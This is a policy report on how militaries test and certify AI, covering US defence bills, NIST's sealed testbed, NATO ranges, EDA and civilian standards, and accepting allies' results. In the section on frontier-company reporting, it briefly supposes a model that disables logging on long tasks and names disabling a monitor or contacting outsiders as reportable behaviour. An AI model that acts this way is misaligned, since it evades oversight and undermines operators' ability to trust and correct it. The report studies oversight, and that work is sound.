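An AI system is "major" only if it has at least 500 Pentagon users a year, supports military operations or another departmental function, and affects an important information system. Systems still in research are exempt. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, meets the first condition. A planning agent that serves 24 staffs of 20 officers has 480 users and does not have to be assessed, but one more staff would bring it to the threshold. The drone might have thousands of operators and still be exempt if nobody treats its onboard computer as part of an important information system.

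Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. A targeting agent with 30 users could do far more harm than a chatbot that answers 50,000 people's questions about leave. Congress could keep the user threshold for office software and drop it for anything that helps plan or direct the use of force.

#### What the Pentagon has done

The deadline for setting up the team passed in June 2026, but the Pentagon does not appear to have said publicly whether the team exists. The statute requires a briefing to the defence committees within 30 days of each completed step but no public notice, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence about whether the team has been set up. The framework is not due until June 2027, and programmes that receive new models before then have only the existing guidance and policies to follow.

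Other groups are writing rules on overlapping subjects. Section 1535 of the same act created an AI Futures Steering Committee, which must produce a policy for evaluating advanced AI and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed, and they note that it has no staff or budget of its own. The Congressional Research Service describes another section that calls for AI testing standards for the intelligence agencies. The June 2026 presidential memorandum also ordered standard test methods. The framework could bring these efforts together, but section 1533 does not require the team to reconcile its work with theirs.

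### Section 1512

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put in place a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover tampering with models, hostile instructions hidden in model inputs, theft of models and attacks through suppliers. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring systems to guard against corruption and manipulation.

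This section has no minimum number of users, so the 480-user planning agent would need protection against a hostile document in its report stream, even though no one would have to assess the quality of its plans. An agent's security and the quality of its plans are hard to separate. For example, a test might plant a false bridge limit in a scout's report. Either an enemy or a tired scout could introduce such an error, so testers could run the test once and use the result to assess both security and ordinary reliability.

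The Pentagon also had to send Congress a report by 31 August on how well its AI security practices work, including gaps in its defences and the risks of unauthorised AI software. Neither the policy nor the report appears to be public. A public version could omit the weaknesses and still include the test standards contractors have to meet.

### The defence bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress passes a defence act almost every year, and the bill for fiscal year 2027 has several versions. The House committee approved its version on 4 June 2026 by 44 votes to 12, according to MeriTalk, and the Senate committee finished its version the same month. The full House passed a bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text based on the House bill and the Senate committee's bill. At that point the compromise still needed votes in both chambers and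 the president's signature.

| Text | Standing on 8 December 2026 | Main changes to testing |
|---|---|---|
| House subcommittee text, May | Draft | A framework for fielding models in 30 days; wider rules for AI that influences the use of force |
| Senate committee bill, June | Approved in committee | A duty on the operational test office to ensure that AI weapons work |
| Compromise text, December | Not yet law | Test hubs, a list of facilities, drone corridors |

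#### The compromise text

The compromise, named the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, has sections on regional test hubs, a repository for test and evaluation, and corridors for small-drone testing and training. Another section would change the alternative test pathway that Congress created a year earlier. One section covers the operational test office's deputy directors and the "availability of annual reports". The office had taken its public reports offline by August.

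A May draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would give the Test Resource Management Center 180 days to build a searchable repository of test sites, including those that states, universities and companies own. Each entry would describe the site's instruments and say whom to contact for range time. The center could also open hubs in the United States or abroad, choosing places with realistic threats and weather.

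That would help a drone programme find snow or farmland near its unit. But the May draft would not require the sites to check their instruments against one another, so the same drone could still get different scores at two sites.

#### The House committee's text

The same May draft would write the Pentagon's 30-day target into law by requiring the chief AI officer to create a framework for putting new AI on shared Pentagon platforms within 30 days of its public release. The framework would include adversarial security tests and a registry of each system's versions and performance. The registry would make it much easier to tell which test results still apply after an update.

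The draft also calls for annual reports to Congress on progress toward the 30-day objective, with measures of how long it takes to evaluate, authorise and deploy AI. It does not call for a measure of how many serious faults the evaluation missed. An office that has to report only its speed will have good reason to shorten its tests. Reporting the number of faults that users found in the first 90 days as well would give Congress some idea of what faster evaluation had missed.

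Another section would require the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies within a year. The revised rules would extend to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about the use of force, and the draft mentions operational planning. The planning agent would therefore need testing that reflects the risk of its mission, even though it is not a weapon.

#### The Senate committee's text

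The Senate committee wanted more detailed rules. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the committee's draft, which essentially bans using AI to launch nuclear weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft largely follows a bill that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, both Democrats, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority on the committee accepted that language.

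The Coons–Reed bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, would split testing authority between two offices. The research chief would verify a system before development and again before fielding. The operational test office would have to ensure that the system works under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, "regardless of the acquisition pathway". That phrase would close the gap that leaves most fast-track programmes without oversight, but it would do little to make up for the test office's loss of two-thirds of its budget.

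Each verification would last three years. A headquarters that changed models every 30 days could use 36 models in that time. The bill would treat a "substantially similar" variant of a verified system as verified, though other clauses would require tests after changes to ensure that safety features still work. Someone would still have to decide whether two language models from the same supplier are substantially similar. Comparing their failures on the same sealed tasks would be a better guide than comparing their names or sizes.

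The exemptions would also leave out much of the AI that militaries use. An unarmed drone would be exempt, even if its operator passed every sighting to an artillery battery. It is unclear whether the planning agent would be exempt, because the bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" in general but exempts autonomous systems that are not weapons.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) comes closer to common tests. It would give the operational test office 18 months to publish standards for testing AI components in autonomous weapons, with benchmarks for reliability, robustness, security and how well people perform when working with the machine. The office would also certify that testers had checked the weapon's reliability, including after any significant software update. Public standards would let a small company test its product before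 bidding, and they need not reveal the sealed test images. The Arms Control Association says the Senate committee used substantial parts of this bill as well.

Congress can use funding to get common methods. A narrower provision in the committee's full bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would limit funds for the Test Resource Management Center's containerised instruments until the Pentagon reported on a common design for instruments that test uncrewed vessels.

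### Reporting by frontier AI companies

A separate proposal would make AI companies tell the Pentagon more about the models they sell it. Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand want new rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Secretary would have 180 days to issue them. The Senate committee's June bill already had a section with a very similar title, so parts of the idea predate the October report.

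Companies would have to disclose who can access a model's parameters, and any past cases in which the model evaded safeguards or acted without being prompted. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours, and weaknesses and worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

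The bill would help testers decide when to repeat a test, though it would not require anyone to run one. Suppose a company learns that its model sometimes disables logging on long tasks. Under the bill, the headquarters using the model could hear within days about a fault it might otherwise find only by accident. It could then stop giving the agent long tasks and add a logging check to its next trial.

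The seven-day limit runs from when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company could first spend a month deciding whether it is. The Pentagon could reduce this delay by listing behaviours that always count as material, such as disabling a monitor or contacting someone outside the system. The $100 million threshold would exclude the small firm that might supply the drone's recognition model.

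### NIST's testbed as a model

In July 2026, NIST opened a sequestered testbed that scores models on data their developers never see. NIST also has no weapon to sell or field. A military body could copy both features.

In a military version, the Army could own a sealed set of tank images while the operational test office ran every company's model on it. A programme would get its full results, and other services could see them before buying the same drone. The scores should not be published, because an enemy who read that the model found only 20% of tanks under one kind of netting would buy that netting. The office could publish the method, the number of trials and the names of the models tested, so that Congress could at least see whether testing had happened.

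Commercial language models are harder to test this way. If a model runs on its supplier's computers, every question in the sealed test is sent to those computers. Even if the supplier promised not to look, testers would have to treat the questions as exposed. Testing the models on the Pentagon's classified networks could keep the questions from the suppliers' staff if the contracts barred suppliers from reading the logs.

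A military copy would suit the drone's recognition model better than it would suit the planning agent, but the copy could be running before the section 1533 framework is finished.

### Britain, India and China

Britain has made more of its process compulsory. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive its organisations must follow. Each must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Teams assess a system's risks in its intended use, and higher risks go to more senior officials for approval. The directive covers a system's whole life, including testing and later changes.

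JSP 936 leaves the detailed measures and pass marks to individual projects, so two British drone teams could both comply with it and still score their tests differently. Britain therefore has a common way of deciding who is responsible for a system, but no common test. The United States still lacks a common way of assigning responsibility for most AI. The British approach could work there as an interim step, since naming a responsible officer takes much less time than writing a test framework.

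In October 2024, India's Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in the armed forces. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. India intends the framework for both developers and evaluators, which should help them agree early on what a test will cover. The public announcement does not appear to give any body the power to stop a system that fails. China's 2021 position paper on military AI calls for human control over weapons but sets no test procedure.

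These documents describe what each government wants its forces to do. Without published test results, outsiders can't tell whether a British or Indian drone faces stricter tests than an American one.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Even with a common test, someone must decide what score is good enough. Section 1533 leaves its team to set performance standards, and the Coons–Reed bill sets no limit on how often a drone may mistake a bus for a tank.

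A strong argument for leaving that judgement to commanders is that they know what happens without the system. Suppose a drone must find 95% of tanks to pass but finds only 90%, while scouts with binoculars find 70%. An independent tester would fail the drone, but a commander about to face 100 tanks would rightly want it, because it would find 20 more of them than the scouts would. Commanders are also responsible for the mission, and conditions can change faster than officials in the capital can revise a pass mark.

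The argument is weaker when the risk falls on other people. Suppose the same drone mislabels three buses in 100 as tanks, while scouts mislabel one. The soldiers benefit from the extra tanks the drone finds, but it endangers the passengers on two more buses in every 100. A commander may care deeply about those passengers and still give their safety too little weight during a battle.

An independent tester is better placed to report both effects honestly, but that doesn't qualify the tester to choose between them. Testers seldom bear the consequences of delay, so they may be too cautious, and data can't settle how many tanks a system must find to justify misidentifying one bus.

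A legislature has the best claim to make that choice on the public's behalf. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress in October 2026 to use the fiscal year 2027 act to do so. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo saying that human oversight under the Coons–Reed bill would apply "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The bill itself has an unusual mechanism that would let the Secretary exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The Secretary would have to notify the defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

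That gives elected members a real veto, but 30 days is a short time to judge a technical finding. The bill does not require the notice to include test data. A committee would need at least the number of trials, the test conditions and the failures of both systems, because a finding of "safer" could be based on 50 flights in good weather.

#### Does competition weaken the limits?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* in 2025 that security competition is lowering safety standards. They note that early risk analyses for nuclear systems established limits that engineers still use for dangerous equipment. Governments have agreed on no such limits for AI. In their account, AI companies and some safety organisations have instead set tolerances shaped by a supposed arms race, and the result is a race to the bottom. They want military AI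 to meet established safety thresholds and the public to have a say in how much harm is acceptable.

The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy fits this account well because it openly accepts imperfect models for the sake of speed. Even the senators who want stricter rules cite the race first. The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) states in its summary of the Coons–Reed bill that the "strategic threat environment demands speed" and then adds that speed must be matched with care.

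A standard can weaken without anyone making a reckless decision. Suppose a force accepts one mislabelled civilian vehicle in 1,000. Each year a rival appears to make progress, and officials raise the limit by 50%. After five years the limit is nearly eight in 1,000. Officials could slow this by comparing each new proposal with the original limit instead of last year's, and by stating what evidence about the rival justifies the change.

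The history of nuclear safety also counts against part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument. Its strict limits came out of the Cold War, so intense competition does not always lower standards. This may be because a nuclear accident would have killed the competing country's own citizens, while the people on a bus that a military AI mislabels are usually in another country. If so, competition should weaken limits on harm to foreign civilians more than limits on harm to a country's own troops. Recording the two kinds of limit separately would show whether it does.

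#### Dividing the decision

The three groups could split the decision. Congress could set a ceiling on harm to civilians, an independent office could decide whether the evidence shows that a system stays below it, and commanders could decide everything below the ceiling, including how many missed tanks to tolerate. In an emergency, a senior official could exceed the ceiling and tell Congress. Congress has a precedent for this in section 1061 of the 2026 act. Basumallik and colleagues write that it gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify the defence committees in writing when it waives Directive 3000.09. They also suggest that detailed rules on autonomous weapons should expire after a year or two, so that Congress has to revisit them.

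Legislators would have to set a maximum error rate that testers can check. Testers would need 2,995 error-free encounters to support a limit of one mislabelled civilian vehicle in 1,000. A stricter limit of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. At ten encounters a day, testing would take 82 years, so officials would ask for a waiver.

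## Alliance and civilian standards bodies

A country could avoid some of this testing by relying on an ally's results. That would help in Europe, where the workload of test centres has grown significantly in two years, according to the European Defence Agency's *5th Test and Evaluation Community Days Conference* (2026). But the two countries would first have to agree on a standard for what a result means.

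### Five kinds of standard

People use the word "standard" for documents that do quite different jobs.

| Kind | What it settles | Example for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What words mean | A "false alarm" is a box around anything that is not a military vehicle |
| Process standard | What an organisation must do | Developers record where every training image came from |
| Test method | How to measure something | Fly past tanks at four set heights and count a hit if the box covers half the tank |
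| Performance threshold | What result is good enough | The model finds at least 95% of tanks |
| Certificate | Who vouches for the result | An approved laboratory signs for one version of the model |

Agreement gets harder further down the table because each row leaves fewer decisions to individual governments. A vocabulary imposes no obligations. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), a taxonomy for aviation, states that it is not meant to provide guidance or objectives. A process standard creates paperwork but lets each country keep its own measures. A test method is more demanding, because a range that has been counting hits differently must change its software and can no longer compare its old scores with its new ones.

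A test threshold determines which companies' products pass and how much danger to civilians is acceptable. An official who fields a drone because a foreign laboratory certified it must answer for the consequences if the laboratory was wrong.

A buyer also learns less from the easier kinds of standard. Two developers can follow the same process, and one's drone may still find twice as many tanks as the other's.

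### NATO

NATO usually sets standards through standardisation agreements (STANAGs), which allies negotiate and then implement nationally. A catalogue from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence lists agreements on subjects such as minefield records, fuel consumption units and military post. NATO does not appear to have published a STANAG that sets a test method for AI.

NATO's Data and AI Review Board turns the alliance's six principles for responsible AI into practical tools. Each ally nominates one member. In February 2023 the board began work on a certification standard, which was due by the end of that year according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a page last updated on 30 November 2026, records the start of that work but not its completion.

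Even a finished standard would leave most of the testing problem unsolved. The board's terms of reference describe "a process standard", despite the word "certification". It would be mandatory for NATO's own bodies and voluntary for allies. The board must also avoid creating unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

NATO's Science and Technology Organization could supply some of the missing methods. It draws on more than 6,000 scientists, and in January 2026 it released a study of meaningful human control over military AI, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. Allies can use its studies but are not required to follow them.

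#### Ranges and badges

The alliance has moved faster on test sites. Its 2024 AI strategy called for an alliance-wide testing "landscape" built partly on the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. DIANA's network had grown to 182 centres in 28 countries that March. In June 2025 Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed to set up a network of "innovation ranges", and the Latvian range for uncrewed systems began its first test campaign nine months later. The Atlantic Council's *Innovation ranges* reports that the plan for these ranges is for testers to finish assessing a product within a year of identifying it.

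The ranges test counter-drone systems for an "innovation badge". UK Defence Journal reports that the badge rates a system from one to ten in several situations, such as protecting a convoy or a border, with no overall pass or fail. Countries therefore don't have to agree on a passing score, and one that worries about convoys can set its own minimum for convoys. NATO planned to award the first badges by September 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace*.

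Badges may strongly influence buyers. One technology company told Euronews (2025) that NATO's "stamp of approval" had helped it work with governments. Each score should therefore include the number of trials it is based on.

### The European Defence Agency

The European Defence Agency (EDA) helps EU governments cooperate on military equipment, but it cannot make them adopt a test. Its strategy for 2025 to 2035, outlined in *Defence Test & Evaluation Fit for the Future*, aims to harmonise national test procedures. The agency also keeps a database of more than 300 test organisations and capabilities. The EDA's *Test, Validation, and Verification* acknowledges that autonomous systems lack universal certification standards and that criteria differ between countries, which makes it hard to get a system approved in several countries.

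The European Defence Agency's main document on the subject is *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper of proposals and not a standard. It finds that most existing AI standards are not specific to any sector, and that most work on trustworthy AI is still limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Two military needs are missing: training with scarce data and "incremental qualification", which means quickly approving small updates, such as an overnight change to a model to deal with an enemy's new tactic.

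The white paper recommends that experts select the best civilian standards for defence and list the gaps. It also recommends a standard way to evaluate general-purpose AI in military work, including mission planning, which would cover the planning agent. These questions were still unsettled in autumn 2026, when the European Defence Agency chose AI-enabled and autonomous systems as the theme of its test conference in Kiel (*Test & Evaluation Community Days*, 2026).

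### Civilian bodies

#### ISO/IEC and IEEE

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint committee of national standards bodies on AI. Its best-known document, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Callahan notes that the standard is voluntary and that the US military adopts ISO standards where appropriate. Like other process standards, ISO/IEC 42001 does not show how well a product performs.

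ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closer to a test method. It describes how to use mathematical proof to check that a neural network's answer stays the same for every change of input within a stated limit. That could work for a change that is easy to define, such as a 10% change in brightness, but nobody has an equally simple way to define every pattern that mud can make on a tank.

IEEE, an engineers' association, contributed a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning those values into requirements. ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 in 2022. For the drone, the process might produce a requirement that the model not label ambulances as military vehicles. Testers would still have to turn that requirement into a measurable claim.

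#### Aviation

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the aviation industry, formed a joint AI group in 2019. Its main standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers how to develop aviation products that use machine learning and get them approved. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls it a process standard. In August 2025 the group expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

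The first edition covers only supervised learning that finishes before the product enters service. It applies well to the drone's recognition model but hardly at all to the planning agent. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

Aviation standards also have a different purpose. The EDA white paper distinguishes safety, which concerns accidents, from the ability to complete a mission against an enemy who deliberately interferes. A drone that fails to find tanks could still be safe to fly.

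### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

European civilian standards for AI get much of their force from the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2024. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards to accompany the act. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the act. In 2025 the European Defence Agency (EDA) expected these standards to be late.

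The AI Act does not apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a company that sells a drone only to armies does not have to follow the standards under the act. A defence ministry can still require them in a contract, but a company that failed to meet them would then be in breach of the contract rather than the act.

The act's military exclusion depends on use, so it does not apply when an army lends its drone to police searching for a suspect. A recognition model that its maker also sells for civilian work may already have the required documentation, which would save military testers some effort, but that documentation would cover only the civilian uses. The people writing the standards have little reason to include camouflage or jamming, since the law behind their work leaves out the armies that face them.

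### How one country could accept another's results

The precedent of ammunition suggests that harmonising tests across countries can be slow. In 2010 the governing board of the European Defence Agency (EDA) approved a network of national ammunition safety authorities to help harmonise testing. In March 2026 each EU country still applied its own procedures, so a manufacturer often had to repeat tests for each customer. The agency's *EDA to coordinate ammunition qualification tests* (2026) describes a €50 million programme to change that, starting with 155 mm artillery shells. If the programme works, a shell tested in one country would not need retesting in another.

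The network's methods transfer fairly well to AI. Countries need laboratories they trust and a shared test method, so that "95% of tanks found" means the same thing in each country. The European Defence Agency's *Harmonising ammunition qualification* proposes endorsed test houses, standard reports and a minimum package of safety data. ISO/IEC 17025 sets general requirements for laboratories' competence and impartiality, and national accreditation bodies check laboratories against it. An AI laboratory would need further checks on how it seals data and who can see the scores.

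Common reference tests show whether laboratories agree. In ammunition "round robins", laboratories from several countries run the same test and compare results, as the European Defence Agency (2023) explains. For the drone, two laboratories could run one frozen model on the same 500 unclassified images, each showing one tank. Suppose one laboratory counts 430 tanks found and the other 405. With the same images and settings, the model should draw the same boxes around tanks, so the difference probably comes from how the laboratories prepare the images or count hits. Even a difference of one tank would need an explanation. This makes results easier to compare than in tests with shells, which vary from one to the next.

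Two countries can each keep a sealed set of test images and score the other's model on it. Neither country shows its images to the other, but each has to hand over its model. If neither is willing to go first, a laboratory in a third country could hold both the images and the models.

### A model arrives without its test data

Suppose an ally receives the drone's recognition model with a test report that breaks the results down by terrain. The test images are secret and stay with the supplier country.

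| Terrain | Tanks in the test | Tanks found | Share found | Share of the ally's expected encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open farmland | 2,400 | 2,328 | 97% | 30% |
| Edge of woodland | 600 | 522 | 87% | 70% |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,850 | 95% | |

The model detects 95% of tanks overall, with 87% detected near woodland and 97% elsewhere. The ally expects to meet 70% of tanks near woodland, so it recalculates the overall rate as 0.3 × 97% + 0.7 × 87% = 90%. Without seeing any images, it learns that the model will probably miss twice as many of the tanks it meets as the original figure suggests (10% instead of 5%). The ally could not have calculated this from a report that gave only the total, which is a good reason for a standard report format.

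Other parts of the report are harder to check from outside.

| Question | What the ally can verify | What it must test again |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the model the laboratory tested? | Its digital fingerprint matches the one in the report | Accuracy, if engineers compress the model to fit another processor |
| Did the laboratory score it properly? | Both countries' laboratories agree on a reference test | Nothing, if they agree |
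| Are the labels right? | A cleared inspector checks a random sample at the supplier's site | Nothing, if the sample is clean |
| Had the model already seen the test images? | The laboratory's access logs and its accreditation | Performance on the ally's own sealed images |
| Does it work in the ally's conditions? | Results for terrain that both countries share | Snow, the ally's camera and the ally's own vehicles |
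| Can an enemy fool it? | Which attacks the red team tried, and its budget | Attacks with local materials |
| Do operators use it well? | The supplier's trial design | A trial with the ally's operators |

The inspector needs only a small sample. If 59 randomly chosen clips all have correct labels, the ally can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the labels are wrong. The EDA white paper warns that compressing a model to fit a small processor can change its behaviour, and the fingerprint will no longer match. Running the original and compressed versions on the same recorded frames would show where they differ.

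The ally should also spot-check the main claim. It could stage 100 encounters in open farmland, where the reported detection rate is 97%, and expect 95% to allow for its own range being slightly harder. It would then query the report if the model missed ten or more. A model with a true rate of 95% would miss that many less than 3% of the time. The check would catch a serious exaggeration, such as a true rate of only 85%, about 94% of the time, but it would catch a true rate of 90% only slightly more than half the time.

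The ally needs to test the drone properly in snow, because the report contains no evidence about those conditions. About 140 encounters would measure a detection rate near 90% to within five percentage points. In total, the ally would run 240 encounters plus its attacks and operator trial, instead of repeating all 3,000. Although a shell design can keep its approval for years, this saving lasts only until the supplier sends a new model, and the supplier may retrain the drone's model next month.

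### Interoperability

Even allies that never accept each other's test results will need some common tests if their systems fight together. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), by Josh Wallin, describes a hypothetical case in which two loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before diving on a target) from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other, with equal confidence, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from referring the decision to a person.

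Two systems from different manufacturers might each have passed their own test easily. If both classify vehicles as friendly or enemy with 95% accuracy, and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 9.5% of vehicles (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Neither manufacturer's test shows what happens when they disagree.

Two models that learned from the same images may make the same mistakes, so agreement alone is not the goal. If each model is wrong about 5% of vehicles and their errors coincide completely, they never disagree, but both are wrong about that 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about only 0.25% of vehicles. A joint test should therefore show both drones the same vehicles and record how often they disagree, how often they share an error, and what they do in each case.

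Better communication does not solve this. Shephard Media's *NATO experiments with solutions to integrate networks, AI and uncrewed systems* describes NATO's yearly experiments in Latvia on that integration, but Wallin's munitions could exchange their classifications perfectly and still have no rule for choosing between them. Wallin calls for behavioural standards, similar to the procedures that human operators learn. One such standard might require every drone to hold fire if any drone in the group identifies the target as friendly. Testers could check compliance with that rule, but it would let an enemy protect a tank by fooling a single drone.

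The planning agents of two armies could fail together because they interpret the same unit differently. For example, an American agent might record a bridge's limit as "60 tons", meaning short tons, or about 54 tonnes. A European agent might then read it as 60 tonnes and send a 58-tonne tank across. Each agent would have passed tests that used only its own army's documents.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If each of NATO's 32 members fielded one such system, there would be 496 pairs to test. With the common simulation tools Wallin recommends, each country could instead test its system against the same simulated partner. That would take 32 tests and would catch a system that breaks the shared rules. Members would still need live exercises to find problems specific to one pair.

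### Objections to common published standards

#### Enemies and developers will study the test

An enemy can learn from a published test method which coverings and distances testers use, and so which ones they may have neglected. Developers can exploit the method too, by training on those coverings and little else. Both risks depend on how much detail is public. Governments could publish the method and keep the images, the current coverings and the detailed scores secret, as with a military version of NIST's testbed. The experts whose model practices CNAS summarised asked states to release "aspects" of their testing, which is compatible with keeping those details secret.

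Testers can also measure training to the test by publishing a practice set and keeping a sealed set made by the same method. A model that finds 96% of tanks in the practice set and 84% in the sealed one has probably learned the practice set. Keeping the method secret would favour established contractors, who can usually guess better than newcomers how testers will judge a product.

#### Committees are too slow

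The record supports this objection. The aviation group has worked for seven years without publishing its main standard. NATO's certification standard is almost three years past its deadline and has no public completion date. The harm from these delays depends on the technology. The drone's recognition model still learns from labelled images, as such models did in 2019, so a standard for supervised learning will be late but useful. Planning agents built on language models, however, did not exist when the group started.

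One remedy is to put the parts that age quickly in a separate annex. The method of counting hits can stay in a main document that changes every five years, while a small group revises the list of targets and coverings every few months. Some governments can also start without the rest, as the six allies in NATO's range network did.

#### Vendors can shape the rules

Companies supply much of the expertise. The aviation group's two chairs work for Airbus and Thales. The EDA white paper has 16 authors, ten of whom, including the Thales chair, work for companies. The paper calls tricks such as painting tanks pink "a very remote concern" while AI still lacks basic abilities, although it says elsewhere that enemies can be expected to mislead AI through concealment. There is no evidence that commercial interest motivated the dismissal of such tricks, but a standard based on it would omit tests that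 many products might fail.

A test rule that looks harmless can determine who wins. For example, a test might contain 1,000 tanks, 300 of them so far away that they look tiny in the image.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby tanks found | 665 of 700 (95%) | 616 of 700 (88%) |
| Distant tanks found | 120 of 300 (40%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| All tanks found | 78.5% | 85.6% |

Model B is better overall, but model A scores higher if its maker persuades the committee to exclude tiny objects because their labels are unreliable, which might be true.

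Excluding companies would leave committees without people who know how the models work. It makes more sense to publish every member's employer and let companies help write the test methods, while governments set the thresholds. Before adopting a rule, a committee could also score several existing models with and without it. If the models' ranking changes, military users should decide whether the rule reflects their mission.

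### What political declarations ask of testing

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, is not legally binding. Under the declaration, states should test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout each system's life, and make sure that systems which keep learning do not lose their critical safety features. It sets no test method or pass mark.

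The CNAS model practices, which come from unofficial talks, suggest that governments draw on civilian standards, consider common rules for investigating serious incidents, and discuss what role the United Nations should have. They also raise the question of which testing practices could go into a binding agreement. For now, a government that tests a drone in 50 encounters and one that tests it in 5,000 could both say they had honoured the declaration.
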